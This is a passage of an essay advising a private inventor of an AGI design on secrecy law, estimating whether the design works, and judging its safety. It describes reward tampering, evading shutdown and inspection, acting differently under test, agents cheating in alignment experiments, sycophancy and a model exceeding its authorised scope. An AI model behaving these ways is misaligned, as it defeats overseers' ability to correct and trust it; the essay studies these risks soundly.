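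These orders are rare but have become more common. IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025) reports about 50 for every 600,000 applications a year, which fits 2020 better than 2024. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*, the government issued 45 new orders in fiscal year 2020 and 356 in 2024, when 6,471 were in force. Most involve inventors who work for the government or its contractors. None of the new orders in 2024 were imposed on private inventors, compared with 25 the year before. The video *Your patent sucks* reports 18 new orders on private inventors in 2025 and 6,543 orders in force.

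Private inventors can't easily tell whether they are at risk, because the list of sensitive subjects is secret. The most recent public version dates from 1971 and includes solar generators and inflatable boats. *Breaking Silence*, a self-published book (Rehan, 2026), describes the case of Budimir Damnjanović, who applied in 2007 to patent a spray that would protect aircraft from heat-seeking missiles. The government imposed a secrecy order in 2009, and the patent office found in 2011 that the spray deserved a patent. The Air Force refused him compensation in 2012. He sued, and the patent was issued in 2015.

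Someone who never applies for a patent doesn't risk one of these orders. If someone does apply, the order may come too late, because American law lets inventors publish an invention and apply up to a year later. Nestor sees this as a weakness in the secrecy law, which relies on people applying before they talk.

### Export rules and frontier-AI laws

Under American export rules, an originator could be free to publish a design but need a licence to send it privately to one trusted researcher abroad. The Export Administration Regulations cover technical knowledge as well as goods, but they generally don't apply to published information. Telling a foreign citizen about controlled technology can count as an export even inside the United States. A general AI method may not be on the list of controlled technology, in which case it can go to most countries without a licence. A lawyer can advise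 on this and has a professional duty to keep the design confidential.

The new laws on frontier AI mostly don't cover people like MrLight. California's 2025 law applies to developers who train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, which would take a computer performing 10 trillion operations a second over 300,000 years. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

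Like the limits in MIRI's proposed agreement, these thresholds would miss a design that needed little computing power. The agreement would require governments to set up a way to report such a design, but these laws don't. California lets members of the public report critical safety incidents, but these involve harm, theft or loss of control with an existing model. Its whistleblower protections cover employees of frontier developers, so they wouldn't help an outsider who wanted to warn about a design.

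## How likely is it that the design works?

A researcher or official who hears from a stranger with an AGI design will probably assume that it doesn't work. The originator should start with the same assumption, but the size of the chance also matters, because a design with a one in fifty chance of working deserves far more effort than one with a one in a million chance. Nobody keeps a register of private AGI designs, so an estimate has to start from things people have counted, such as AGI projects and proposed improvements to existing AI systems.

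### What happened to earlier AGI projects

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank, has twice tried to list every active AGI project in the world. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) found 45. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) found 72, but the increase came mostly from a more thorough search. Using its better methods, the 2020 survey revised the 2017 count to 70, and 57 of those projects were still active in 2020. The other 15 on the new list had started since 2017.

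The count of 72 active projects used a loose definition of "active". It included any project that had shown some activity in the previous three years, even a blog post, and even if the project had since disbanded. Fitzgerald and colleagues separately listed many projects that claimed to work on AGI but showed no other evidence of doing so. An originator with an untested idea has more in common with those projects than with the 72.

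The two lists together cover 85 projects, none of which had built an AGI by 2020. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because if each project had a 3% chance of success, there would still be about a 1 in 13 chance that all 85 failed. Some projects were also unfinished, such as OpenCog, which grew into the Hyperon system that Goertzel is still building. OpenAI and DeepMind were already two of the four largest projects in 2020, when the largest had over 100 times as many staff as the smallest. They now build some of the most capable AI systems, but doing so took a great deal of money, data and computing power as well as good ideas. The surveys therefore suggest that an AGI project's chance of success is at most a few percent, but they can't show whether it is much lower.

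### Published improvements that failed a second test

There is better evidence about smaller ideas. Since the transformer appeared in 2017, researchers have published many changes meant to improve it, and others have retested some of them under equal conditions.

Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, rebuilt several dozen variants of the transformer and trained each at about the same size, or with about the same amount of computation, as an ordinary transformer. Most didn't meaningfully improve performance. The ones that did were mostly minor changes, made the model bigger or slower, or had been developed in the same codebase the team used for its tests.

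Narang and colleagues checked whether they had built the failed ideas wrongly or used settings that didn't suit them. They asked the inventors of 12 techniques to review the code, and the six who answered all confirmed that it was correct. They also tried 25 configurations of one variant, the Universal Transformer, which runs the same layer repeatedly to refine its answer. It improved a little but never performed as well as the ordinary transformer.

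In the closest successor, *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (2026), Zhao, Lu and colleagues at Tencent tested 19 newer changes on models with 1.2 billion parameters, about five times the size used in 2021. Training begins from random numbers, so scores vary by chance. To measure how much, they trained the unmodified model three times. Two changes beat it by more than chance could easily explain, and five were clearly worse than making no change. One of the two better changes, HybridNorm, then failed to train in each of three attempts at 3 billion parameters.

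That leaves one change in 19. The rate is imprecise because Zhao and colleagues chose the changes by hand, didn't tune the settings for each, and couldn't test models as large as those in which some inventors had reported gains. But specialists had published results for every change, and they claimed only a modest improvement to something that already worked. An outsider with an AGI design is making a much bigger claim with much less evidence. A starting estimate of one in 10,000 is a guess, but it doesn't seem too low.

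### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

Designs can also fail less obviously, by producing impressive results for reasons their inventors have misunderstood. In *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (June 2025), Wang, Li and colleagues, most of them at the Singapore company Sapient Intelligence, described a small neural network loosely inspired by the brain. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) had 27 million parameters, about 1/6,500 as many as GPT-3, and learned each kind of task from about 1,000 examples. It solved nearly all of a set of extremely hard Sudoku puzzles and found the best routes through large mazes, while leading language models scored zero on both.

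HRM attracted the most attention for its result on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that many researchers treat as a test of general reasoning. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. HRM scored 40.3%, against 34.5% for OpenAI's o3-mini-high and 21.2% for Claude 3.7. Wang and colleagues described HRM as a potential "transformative advancement toward universal computation".

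HRM has two linked modules. The low-level module does several quick steps of detailed work while the high-level module stays fixed. The high-level module then uses the result to update once, which gives the low-level module a new starting point. After a few such cycles, the network produces a draft answer. It can then stop, or feed its internal state back in and repeat the whole process. Wang and colleagues attributed HRM's performance to the hierarchy of slow planning and fast detailed work.

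By the time ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the ARC-AGI puzzles, decided to test HRM, posts about the model had drawn more than 4 million views. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, published in August 2025, first reports a score of 32% on puzzles that nobody outside ARC Prize could have trained on. Some drop from the score on the public puzzles was normal, and a model that had merely fitted itself to those puzzles might have scored 10% or less, so HRM's ability was real. On the harder ARC-AGI-2 it scored 2%, which ARC Prize did not count as meaningful progress.

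Its researchers then changed one part of the system at a time, using the public puzzles:

| Change | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Replace the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size | Falls by about 5 points at most |
| Allow two rounds of refinement instead of one | Rises by 13 points |
| Allow eight rounds instead of one | Doubles |
| Train only on examples from the 400 puzzles used for scoring | Falls from 41% to 31% |
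| Make 300 rotated or recoloured copies of each puzzle instead of 1,000 | Hardly changes |

The hierarchy that gave the model its name contributed little. Repeated refinement, which the original paper discussed relatively little, contributed much more. The refinement resembles the Universal Transformer's method, an old idea that hadn't helped with language but did help with grids.

Most of the score also came from training on the particular puzzles in the test. HRM trained on each puzzle's worked examples, though not on its answer, and learned to connect them with an identifying number. To solve the puzzle, it was then given only the new grid and that number. So the published version couldn't handle a puzzle whose number it hadn't trained on, whereas a person can work directly from a new puzzle's examples.

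Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025) independently found much the same thing in *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*. They removed the high-level module and enlarged the other one to compensate. The simpler version did as well or slightly better, and finished its run in 1 hour 48 minutes instead of 4 hours 21 minutes. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (January 2026) treated it as established that the two-module structure was not the main reason for HRM's performance.

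HRM really did solve hard puzzles with few resources, but its inventors were apparently wrong about why. Anyone who has built a working prototype should worry about making the same mistake, because whether a prototype can be developed into an AGI depends on why it works. If the hierarchy had produced HRM's scores, a larger hierarchy might have reasoned about much more than puzzles. But the scores apparently came from practice on the test's own examples, which gives no reason to expect that.

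### How much the open release helped

ARC Prize could check HRM because Sapient had published the code. ARC Prize verifies only open-source systems that cost less than $10,000 to run and finish within 12 hours. Its researchers could run HRM on hidden puzzles and replace parts of it without relying on Sapient's claims. They had an answer about two months after the paper appeared, and they published their own version of the code so that others could check their work.

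The checking went on long after that. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026), from September, still uses the trained model that Sapient released.

Much of this didn't need a public release. A tester who received the code in confidence could have run the hidden puzzles and swapped out the same parts, though ARC Prize's rules wouldn't allow it. But publication drew attention to HRM, and ARC Prize said it looked into HRM partly because it was so popular. An unknown inventor's private program wouldn't have that popularity to prompt an investigation.

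Publishing HRM also let others reuse the part that worked. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model kept HRM's repeated refinement, dropped its second network and used only about 7 million parameters. According to ARC Prize, which gave it first place among the papers in its 2025 competition, it scored about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. Its trained model was public too, which let Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) examine how much of that score came from the architecture in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*. Within months, outside researchers had found out what was wrong with HRM's explanation and built a smaller and better version. Both outcomes are welcome for a puzzle solver, but the originator of an AGI design is afraid that others will build a better version.

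### Chatbots that agree

HRM's inventors at least had a test score, while many people who have recently proposed AGI designs have only a long conversation in which a chatbot told them their idea was promising.

Developers train chatbots partly on people's judgements of their answers, and people tend to like answers that agree with them. If a user suggests that memory and attention might be the same process, a chatbot may therefore call this a deep insight, then supply equations, code and a name for the theory. Each message builds on the ones before it, so by the hundredth the idea has become the premise of the conversation. If the user asks in that same conversation whether any of it is real, the chatbot often reassures them.

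*Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real*, written for people in this position, advises them to reduce the idea to a specific, testable, quantitative hypothesis of one or two sentences. They should then design an experiment that would disprove the hypothesis if it were false, and publicly record their predictions and planned analysis before running it. After that, they should approach scientists with something easy to assess. Someone with an AGI design shouldn't publish the prediction if it reveals the method, but they can give a friend a hash of it, as described earlier.

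A commenter called this the weakest part of the post. Scientists often work without a hypothesis, for instance when they collect observations or build instruments, and some contribute by explaining existing results. The commenter also worried that readers would feel the rules were there to beat them in an argument, and thought it better to ask whether the person knows the current state of the field and has done the work that would make the idea useful to other scientists.

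The author agreed with most of this but kept the advice, explaining that readers who have been fooled would seize on any suggestion that a testable hypothesis is sometimes unnecessary and decide that their own case was an exception.

Another commenter had done much the same. They had read the post the year before, while deep in a project of this kind, and felt crushed by how much of themselves they recognised in it. But because the chatbot had only helped organise their reasoning, they half-convinced themselves that the warning didn't apply. None of the experts they wrote to replied, and they wouldn't post the ideas publicly in case the ideas were good. They eventually decided to write a paper for peer review so that someone would have to read it.

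This person may have had a good idea. The post doesn't claim that nobody does, and its author pointed out that judges in blind comparisons have rated some ideas from language models as highly as people's. But the commenter's objection matters less for an AGI design than for a theory about nature, because a design implies that a system built a certain way will be able to do certain things. Someone who can't name anything that even a small version should do better than an ordinary program doesn't yet have a design to keep secret.

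A chatbot is more useful for finding out who has tried something similar, because the originator can read the papers it names and doesn't have to trust its opinion of the idea. Another commenter found this one of the most productive questions to ask a chatbot.

### What a passed test is worth

Suppose that one design in 10,000 works, and that the originator has a test that 90% of working designs pass but only 2% of failing designs pass. If the design passes, the chance that it works is still less than half a percent.

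To see why, imagine a million originators. A hundred of them have designs that work, and 90 of those pass. The other 999,900 have designs that don't work, but about 20,000 of these (2%) pass too. Only 90 of the roughly 20,090 designs that pass, or 0.45%, actually work.

If *p* is the chance that the design works before the test, the chance after a pass is

0.9*p* / (0.9*p* + 0.02(1 − *p*)).

A pass multiplies the odds by 0.9 / 0.02, or 45. A second pass on an independent test of the same quality multiplies them by 45 again, which brings the chance to about 17%. A third brings it to about 90%. The starting estimate matters a great deal:

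| Chance before testing | After one pass | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.3% | 67% | 99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.45% | 17% | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0045% | 0.2% | 8% |

The second test must be able to catch mistakes the first one missed. If the program passed because the answers had leaked into its training data, it will pass again on any test with the same leak.

Most tests an originator can run at home are weaker than this one. MrLight had only tested his components separately, and most designs that fail have components that work, because the hard part is getting them to produce intelligence together. Suppose 90% of working designs pass a test of their components and 60% of failing ones do. A pass then multiplies the odds that a design works by only 1.5, and it would take 23 independent passes to make a one-in-10,000 design more likely than not to work. A chatbot's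 approval is even weaker evidence, since chatbots approve of nearly everything.

Small versions are better evidence than components, but they can mislead. Many methods work on small problems and stop working on large ones. HybridNorm looked like one of the best changes at 1.2 billion parameters, but a model using it couldn't be trained at 3 billion. The usual measure during training, how well a model predicts text, can also mislead. Zhao and colleagues tested a change called Sigmoid Attention that was only 2.4% worse than the baseline on this measure but scored 16 points lower on questions and reading tasks. If the main claim is that the system will begin to improve itself once it is large enough, a small version can't test it.

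Small tests are still worth running. Seven models, each with a promising change, finished training at the larger size, and all seven still beat the baseline. Their ranking changed a lot, and the best at the smaller size came sixth among the models that finished. So a careful small test may show whether an idea helps but not how much. Every version in these tests used the same data and almost the same amount of computing, and few private tests are that careful.

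Repeated attempts also make a passing test weaker evidence. An inventor whose first version fails will usually adjust it and try again. If a failing design has a 2% chance of passing on each attempt, 20 independent attempts give it a 33% chance of passing at least once. The eventual pass multiplies the odds that the design works by at most 3 instead of 45. The inventor may not count the 20 attempts because they felt like fixing bugs.

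### What to do about a very small chance

Some people think that a design with a one in 10,000 chance of working isn't worth being careful about. Others reply that the originator should reason as if the design works, because the decision matters only if it does.

The first view leaves out the size of the possible harm. When a mistake could kill billions of people, even a tiny chance of it can justify a small inconvenience, and waiting a month before posting would only make the originator somewhat impatient.

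But this view is right about precautions that take up other people's time. A very small chance that a design works is a good reason not to expect strangers to set aside their own work for it. A safety researcher who gave one working day to each of 10,000 such designs would need about 40 years, and would spend nearly all of it on designs that don't work. That time might otherwise have gone into preventing the same catastrophe.

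The second view is correct when the options differ only if the design works. For example, someone choosing which of two equally discreet friends to confide in can ignore the possibility that the design fails. But the view causes problems when an option also does harm if the design fails. A person who reasons as if the design works may quit their job, spend their savings on computing power and stop listening to critics, and in 9,999 cases out of 10,000 the design will fail.

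Reasoning as if the design works can make people cautious, but it can just as easily persuade them that they must build the AGI before a careless rival does, or that safety researchers urgently need to see it. It also tends to turn into belief. After six months of planning for success, the originator may feel much surer of the design without having learned anything new about it, especially if a chatbot helped make the plans.

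An originator should suppose that the design works when choosing between posting it now and keeping it quiet for a few weeks, because the choice makes little difference if it doesn't. But they need the actual odds to decide whether to leave a job or ask a government for help.

### A cheap private check

A private check can change those odds before the originator has to give up anything important. Suppose 10,000 originators, one of whom has a design that works, privately run the test that passes 90% of working designs and 2% of the others. About 200 designs that don't work will pass, and the working one probably will too. Everyone else can drop the idea without having told anyone. After a second independent test, about five people are left, and a researcher could read all their designs in a week.

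A working design has a 10% chance of failing the test, so a design that fails still has about one chance in 98,000 of working. If the originator quietly drops a working design because it failed, the error does no harm. MrLight meant to publish if he had reached a dead end, but a single failed test wouldn't have proved that he had.

Checks like this needn't be expensive. ARC Prize's full run of HRM on ARC-AGI-1, including the training, cost $148.50. A reasonable check for a design that can run at that scale would be:

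1. look for earlier attempts at the same idea and find out why they failed;
2. write down, before starting, which result would be bad enough to give up on;
3. compare the design with an ordinary method that uses the same data and computing power;
4. replace the new part with something ordinary and see whether the results survive;
5. repeat the comparison several times from different random starting points.

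An excited inventor is likely to skip the fourth step, which overturned HRM's explanation. A coding agent can now do much of this work, but the inventor has to read the code, because the agent may get the hoped-for result by making the comparison unfair. An experienced friend could check the code without seeing the whole design.

Running even a small version of a design that might work carries risks, which depend on what the system can do and what it can access. Some originators also have no small version to run. MrLight said that only a real experiment would prove his method, and he seems to have meant running the whole program. If he was right, no easier test could have changed his initial estimate much, and the only informative test was to run a program he wasn't sure he could stop.

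## Can an existing design be made safe?

The better a design does in private checks, the more it matters whether anyone could make it safe. People who have built or planned AGIs disagree about when the safety work has to happen. Some think it has to shape the design from the beginning, in which case a design made without it is probably a bad place to start. Others think nobody can know what safety requires without building at least part of the system and studying it.

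### Building safety in or adding it later

In 2013 Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, explained why they thought safety had to come first to three sceptics, including Amodei, who would later run Anthropic. According to the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, Yudkowsky had never had much hope of approaching an AGI project on the verge of success and giving it results that would make its system safe. He knew of no technique for turning a powerful system built from arbitrary parts into a Friendly AI.

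Muehlhauser compared AGI to autopilot software. Engineers who write software that must not fail need guarantees about what it will do, so they choose a different architecture from engineers who just want to solve a problem cheaply. He thought the easiest route to AGI was probably a huge patchwork of machine-learning methods, which is very different from what a safety engineer would build.

Yudkowsky thought some parts of a design need more care than others. Amodei asked him about a vision system that learns from statistics in a way nobody can fully explain. Yudkowsky was basically happy to put one inside a Friendly AI, because it reports what it sees and doesn't decide what to do. He was stricter about parts that choose actions, and strictest about parts that let the system change its own code, since a mistake there could permanently change the system's purpose. Someone who has found a better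 way to recognise objects therefore has less to worry about than someone who has designed a complete agent.

Another of the sceptics, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, thought that the more safety research people have done, the later in a system's development they can add safety. Building it in from the beginning would need the least research but much more persuasion, because developers would have to agree to work that way. If he was right, some designs that nobody could have made safe in 2013 might be fixable now, and others might become fixable over the next ten years.

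Goertzel disagreed more fundamentally in a 2010 essay carried by IEET, a technology think tank. He was answering a claim he attributed to the Singularity Institute, that advanced AGI without something like a proof of safety would very likely end the human race. He doubted such a proof was feasible, because it would depend on assumptions about physics that scientists may later revise, and because nobody knows how to turn "safe for people" into the precise goal a proof needs. He also suspected that any highly intelligent system with realistic computing power would be partly unpredictable. He had sketched a design he thought might be provably safe, but it needed far too much computing power to build.

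Goertzel wanted to build early systems, such as artificial toddlers and robot butlers, and study both their ethics and their intelligence. Researchers would develop a theory from what they saw, and humanity would then decide whether to continue, pause or build an AGI Nanny. This works only if the early systems stay weak enough to study. Goertzel expected that they would, because he thought a sudden leap in intelligence was very unlikely until a system had obviously reached the level of a highly intelligent person.

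Legg took a similar position in 2009. He favoured funding several promising AGI teams and developing general ideas about safety in the background. Once one team made serious progress, the focus would shift to making its design as safe as possible. Someone with a working design would already be at that point, but without the team or the background research.

Joshua Fox and Sotala, in *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, expected messy designs to be finished before any provably safe one, and wanted someone to work on imperfect safety measures for the messy designs. They preferred a 40% chance of achieving measures that were 40% safe to a 10% chance of achieving perfect safety. The first option gives a 16% chance of a good outcome, and the second gives 10%. Yudkowsky replied that he had seen many inventors give their ideas a 40% chance of working when he knew the ideas had no chance. He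 thought people content with such odds never examine the problem closely enough to find out why their idea fails.

The numbers were only illustrative, and the comparison reverses if the imperfect measures are less than 25% safe. But Fox and Sotala also pointed out that even a design with a proof would need imperfect measures, because its builders could make mistakes in the proof or in the program. A cryptography researcher who mostly sided with Yudkowsky gave the example of a theorem in a major journal that turned out to be false when a student tried to implement it.

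### Five questions about a design

An originator can examine a design without settling this dispute. Five questions are useful for any design:

1. What is its goal, and who sets it?
2. Can anyone inspect its reasoning?
3. Will it accept correction?
4. Does its behaviour at small scale predict its behaviour at large scale?
5. What happens if it improves itself?

Suppose a program answers people's questions and gets a rating from one to ten for each answer. It changes its own code, runs the new version for a while, and keeps the change if the new version collects more rating points per day. Then it makes another change. This program is much simpler than a real AGI design, but it rewrites itself, which is the feature that worried MrLight.

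The designer might say the system's goal is to give good answers, but the code refers only to rating points. Better answers would earn more points, but so would flattery. A much more capable version could earn the most by altering the file that stores the ratings.

Yudkowsky described an AI that makes people happy because that is the only way it can get them to smile. Once it can produce smiles directly, it stops making people happy. Steinhardt and Amodei thought this would be a very oddly built AI, since it would need a detailed understanding of people to make them smile. Yudkowsky agreed that it would understand the difference between a smile and happiness, but said the programmers would have misunderstood what it was doing. So a more intelligent learner may know what its users want, but this helps them only if its design makes it act on that knowledge.

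Writing a better goal by hand is difficult. MIRI's *Groundwork for AGI safety engineering* considers replacing "don't deceive" with a simpler rule against communicating anything the system believes is false. That rule still allows lies of omission and statements that are literally true but misleading. *System Two Safety* (Legg, 2023) proposes that a safe AGI should be at least as ethical as a competent, highly ethical person. That is a reasonable standard for judging a finished system, but the learner needs a goal it can measure. Whoever controls the program can also change that goal, so the originator's good intentions protect people only while the originator is in control.

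The originator can first **inspect** the learner by reading its code. After 10,000 changes, each kept only because it raised the program's points, a person may be able to read every line without understanding what the whole program does. Yudkowsky worried about relying on a system because it had recognised the last thousand cats, without being able to look inside and see why. The originator can test their inspection by asking a friend to hide a harmful change among the real ones. If the originator can't find it, reading the code offers little protection.

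**Correction** can fail even if nobody programs the learner to resist it. Suppose the originator switches the learner off for inspection one day in ten, and it earns no points on those days. A version that avoided inspections would earn about 11% more points, so the learner would keep any change that had this effect. The originator could remove this advantage by giving the learner a normal day's points whenever it is off, but the learner would still have no incentive to preserve the off switch when rewriting the surrounding code. If being off earned extra points, the learner would favour changes that got it switched off.

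Yudkowsky considered this a hard open problem. Under the system's own goal, being suspended and examined by people would have to be better, in the right circumstances, than carrying on. The learner's inventor could instead use a physical switch that the program can't rewrite, which should work as long as the program can't influence the person holding the switch.

Suppose the learner answers 10,000 test questions without doing any harm. If later questions are independent and come from the same mix, the originator can be 95% confident that the learner will do harm less than about 3 times in 10,000. Yudkowsky trusted statistical guarantees of this kind for the cases they covered. But scaling up the learner changes the conditions of the test. A more capable learner, in a world that offers it new options, may be able to reach the ratings file for the first time, and the guarantee doesn't cover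 that case.

Steinhardt objected that the world changes constantly, so a system that went wrong whenever something changed would never become very intelligent. Yudkowsky answered that a changing world corrects a system's beliefs but not its goals. A system that believes objects fall upwards can notice the mistake when its predictions fail, but a system with a bad goal can predict everything correctly. Amodei suggested that many dangerous AIs might misunderstand the world badly enough to fail before they could do much damage. That may be true of most AGI designs, but an originator asking about safety has to consider the case in which the design works.

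**Self-improvement** adds a risk that can build up with every change. If each rewrite has an independent 0.1% chance of distorting the learner's goal, the chance that at least one does is about 10% after 100 rewrites and 99% after 5,000. Yudkowsky was thinking of a billion rewrites, and over that many, even a one-in-100-million chance each time makes a distortion almost certain. He therefore wanted a method that didn't carry a separate risk for each change. He thought this might be possible because a computer chip is predictable enough for a system to prove things about its own code. MIRI could accept occasional errors in a part such as object recognition, but wanted strong assurance about the part that approves changes.

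This calculation assumes that nobody corrects the errors. Errors needn't accumulate if the originator compares each version with the original and restores a backup when something looks wrong. But this works only if the comparison reveals the problem and the current version doesn't stop the originator from replacing it, so the learner has to be open to inspection and correction.

As described, the learner does badly on all five questions. The originator could make it safer by keeping the rating system, the off switch and the rule for accepting changes on a separate computer, and by allowing only ten changes between inspections. The learner would then improve much more slowly, and anyone who copied the design could leave these precautions out.

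### Testing on an isolated machine

People with designs like this often hear, as MrLight did, that they should test them on a computer with no network connection. When a commenter said that MrLight's program could well kill humanity, he didn't dispute the danger. He replied that humanity was already killing itself and that an AI might be its last chance to survive. Someone who thinks this way may find a reason to continue after almost any test result.

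A small isolated test can show that the program doesn't work, which is the most likely result. It can also reveal obvious failures. For example, the learner's designer could leave an unprotected copy of the ratings file on the machine and see whether any version alters it, or check whether later versions still obey the off switch. If the learner cheats or resists correction when it is small, there is no good reason to expect a larger version to stop.

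Good behaviour in the test is weaker evidence. A small version may leave the ratings file alone because it hasn't discovered the file. The test machine also contains very little of what the system would encounter in use. MIRI explains that an AGI's owners would have reasons to use it in more and more settings, which makes it hard to build a test that represents them all.

A capable system may also behave differently because someone is testing it. If passing an inspection serves its goal, it may choose actions that make it look safer than it is. This can happen without anything like a human motive. Suppose the originator discards every version of the learner that misbehaves in a test. Versions that never misbehave will survive, but so will any that misbehave only outside tests, and the originator can't tell them apart by their test results.

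Isolating a program is difficult. In 2026, AI agents under test at major developers reached outside systems, although these companies had far more security staff than any individual. Even if the machine is isolated, someone has to read the program's output and may then do what it suggests.

Commenters on Fox and Sotala's proposal disagreed about how much several weak barriers can achieve together. One wanted to combine isolation with alarms and other precautions, so that an error in one would not defeat the rest. If three barriers each stop 90% of failures and fail independently, only one failure in 1,000 gets past them all. Another expected a system more intelligent than people to find a weakness shared by all the barriers that nobody had thought of. If the barriers all fail together, one failure in ten gets through. The first estimate is probably closer for a small learner, but the originator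 can't assume that the barriers are independent if the system can outthink its testers.

Yudkowsky thought alarms were worth having as a fallback, because they might show that an approach was unsafe early enough to abandon it. But he expected careless builders to fix whatever had set off the alarm and carry on. If they did this repeatedly, they could end up with a system that no longer set off the alarm but was still unsafe. So the originator should decide before testing which results would make them give up the design.

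### What researchers and developers found in 2026

Modern developers have mostly followed the path that Goertzel and Legg recommended, building large language models first and then studying how to make them behave. Some of the best evidence that this can work comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), a paper from Anthropic and its fellowship programme. In it, AI agents looked for ways to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in existing models, including deception, sycophancy (giving up the truth to agree with the user) and obeying disguised harmful requests.

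For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read the research, proposed a training method and used it to train a small model for about half an hour on one powerful chip. A separate program scored the result on three to five public tests. The agents never saw the test questions and couldn't copy answers from a stronger model. Methods were rejected if they clearly made the small model worse at general knowledge, arithmetic or following instructions.

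Chen and colleagues scored each method by how much it closed the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one. If a model starts at 40% and reaches 85%, the method has closed 75% of the gap. They combined the scores from different tests with a geometric mean, which penalises uneven results. A method that closes 90% of the gap on one test and 10% on another gets 30%, whereas an ordinary average would give it 50%. A method that achieves nothing on one test gets zero overall.

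The agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure, according to Anthropic. For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model's score on a test the agents didn't know about. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. But when agents tried to improve the score on a single test, the improvement didn't carry over to others. An originator who relies on one safety test may therefore get a system that does well on little besides that test.

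On deception, the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap, while proposals from six experienced researchers closed 20%. The comparison favors the agents, because the researchers had at most eight hours and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figures come from the best of about 150 attempts. The low cost is more relevant to an originator. Each agent cost about $4 an hour, so running five for 48 hours would cost about $960, plus chip rental. Anthropic has published the code.

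Anthropic also had a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, work on an early version of Opus 4.8 that had missed most of its usual alignment training. Within 60 hours, Sonnet found a method that closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to use weaker AI systems to make stronger ones safe. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) also describes an agent that reduced sycophancy and political bias in language models with little human help, and *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) reports that agents did better than human researchers at finding ways to train a strong model under a weaker one's supervision.

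All this work depends on being able to measure the problem. Anthropic acknowledges that some failures may be too rare or too new for anyone to have written a test, and that it didn't check whether the improvements last through extensive further training on other tasks. A monitor also found agents cheating in 39 of about 1,600 runs. Some resubmitted the same method hoping for a luckier score, and some hid steps that broke the rules. Anthropic thinks it caught most of the cheating because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its written reasoning, but warns that later models may not.

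*Automated alignment is harder than you think (2026)* describes how, on questions that are harder to check, AI agents might produce convincing safety research with serious errors that neither people nor other agents notice. This could happen even if no agent was trying to sabotage the work. The developers would then be confident in a system that wasn't safe. Whether the learner will keep its goal through a billion rewrites is one of these questions, because nobody has correct answers to score the research against.

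Even a company with extensive experience can't always correct a model in time. In September 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within the scope OpenAI had authorised. The tests revealed the problem before the public had access to the model, but that didn't mean OpenAI could fix it by the planned date. An originator with a new design would have less experience to draw on.

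OpenAI also proposed in September that developers should have to produce a safety case before continuing a frontier training run. A safety case is an argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular purpose in a particular setting. Requiring one during training makes sense because a system may become dangerous before anyone decides to release it. The learner changes itself whenever it runs, so it has no separate training stage, and its originator would need a safety case before starting it and again as it changed. The five questions would be a reasonable outline for one.

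### How much of this applies to a new design

An originator can use more of this work if the design resembles a language model:

| Work on language models | A new neural network trained on text | A program that rewrites its own code |
|---|---|---|
| Tests for deception, sycophancy and similar failures | Usable with few changes | Usable if the program can hold a conversation |
| Corrections through further training | Worth trying | May not apply, or a later rewrite may undo them |
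| Monitoring of written reasoning | Usable if it reasons in words | Usable only if its words reflect how it decides |
| Evidence that corrections work on larger versions | Suggestive, up to 4.7 times the size | Almost none |

Even for a new neural network, a factor of 4.7 may be much too small. *What to do after inventing AGI?* imagines a research team that wants to go from 1 billion parameters to 100 billion, which is about three successive increases of 4.7 times. A method that works after one increase may fail after the next. Chen and colleagues also had to reapply each method to the larger model, so they didn't show that a small model's good behaviour would continue by itself as the model grew.

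For a design that works in a completely different way, the tests will probably be more useful than the corrections. Anyone can test whether a new system sticks to the truth when a user disagrees. If it doesn't, a method that retrains a neural network may not help, and the originator will have to find what in the design causes the problem. That is much easier if they can inspect it. An originator who can't explain why a small version behaves as it does should not build a larger one in the hope that someone will find a correction later.

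## Would others find it anyway?

An originator who decides that a design is too dangerous to build can't stop someone else from arriving at it independently. Silence keeps the design out of the world only until that happens, which could be next week or never. Most designs that work probably fall between these extremes, so silence gives other people some time to prepare.

Someone will eventually find nearly any design that works, but it could take months or decades. So that doesn't settle whether there is any point in keeping quiet, though people often argue that it does.

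### How long the wait might be

Suppose *n* groups are searching in the right area and each has the same chance *r* of finding the design in any year. The average wait until one of them succeeds is about 1/(*n* × *r*) years. If each group has a 10% chance, five groups will take about two years on average and fifty groups about ten weeks.

| Groups searching | 10% chance each per year | 1% each | 0.1% each |
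|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 years | 20 years | 200 years |
| 50 | 10 weeks | 2 years | 20 years |
| 500 | 1 week | 10 weeks | 2 years |

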